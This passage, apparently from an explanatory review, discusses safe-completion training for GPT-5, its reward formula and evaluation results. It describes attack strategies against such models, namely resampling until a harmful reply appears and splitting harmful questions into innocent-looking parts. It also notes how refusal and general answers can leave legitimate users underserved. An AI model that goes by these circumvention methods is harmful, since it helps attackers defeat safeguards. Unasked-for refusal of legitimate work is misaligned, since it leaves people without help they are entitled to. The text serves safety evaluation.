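The remaining approach is to make the answers less harmful, since some attempts will succeed. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. Earlier models such as o3 learned either to comply or to refuse, whereas GPT-5 learned to choose between a full answer, a "safe completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal with an explanation and suggested alternatives.

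The training scores each reply for helpfulness h and safety s, both between 0 and 1, and rewards the product:

$$r=h\cdot s$$

Suppose a full answer to a borderline question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, a general answer scores 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. Multiplying each pair of these invented scores gives rewards of 0.45, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the general answer. If the full answer were a severe violation, its safety score would be zero, and so would its reward.

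Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 and o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5 gave safe replies more often, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 on malicious ones. However, the two models differ in many ways besides the new training. In a comparison between two otherwise matched models, the new training improved safety on prompts with unclear intent, left it about the same on other prompts, and made replies more helpful.

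Unsafe replies also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. This is the strongest evidence that the training reduces what an attacker gains from a success. But an attacker can collect many replies and keep the best one. If each unsafe reply independently had these chances of being that harmful, ten from GPT-5 would include at least one such reply 80% of the time, and ten from o3 would over 99% of the time. To get one, an attacker needs about three times as many unsafe replies from GPT-5 as from o3, which helps but wouldn't stop someone who automates the requests.

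Safe completions also replace the boundary between answering and refusing with two others, one between full and general answers and one between general answers and refusals. The model can flip between replies at either. Larsen's copyright request, which drew all three kinds of reply, shows what this can look like, although those models had different training. OpenAI's policy adds another boundary, because the model should refuse to give even general information to someone who states a clear intent to cause harm.

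The smaller boundaries are still an improvement for most people. The teacher who gets two lines and a summary is better off than one who gets a refusal, and inconsistency matters less when the model's answers vary between two lines and four than when they vary between nothing and the whole verse. Users with a legitimate need for the details, such as a licensed fireworks technician, may be worse off, because they may now get general advice where o3 would have answered in full.

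However, partial answers can be combined. If the model quotes a different two lines each time, someone who keeps asking can put together the whole song. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found a related weakness in GPT-5 using 50 difficult and harmful biology questions. The model answered about 1% of them when asked directly, but 48% of the more innocent-looking questions that covered parts of the same problems. Their experiment split up the questions instead of resampling them, but in both cases a safety check on each reply alone misses what the replies reveal together.

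The *RefusalBench* results showed that partial answers were common by 2026. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, leaving the decision to refuse unchanged and adding explanations and safe alternatives to the refusal. This should make refusals more useful without giving an attacker more help, but it does not stop a model from refusing a request on one attempt and answering it on another.

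Nobody seems to have published how the content of partial answers varies over many attempts at the same request. Yuan and colleagues drew four replies to each prompt and graded them separately, so they could have reported how often at least one of the four was unsafe. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting that kind of cumulative figure in all jailbreak tests, with the same number of replies for every system compared.
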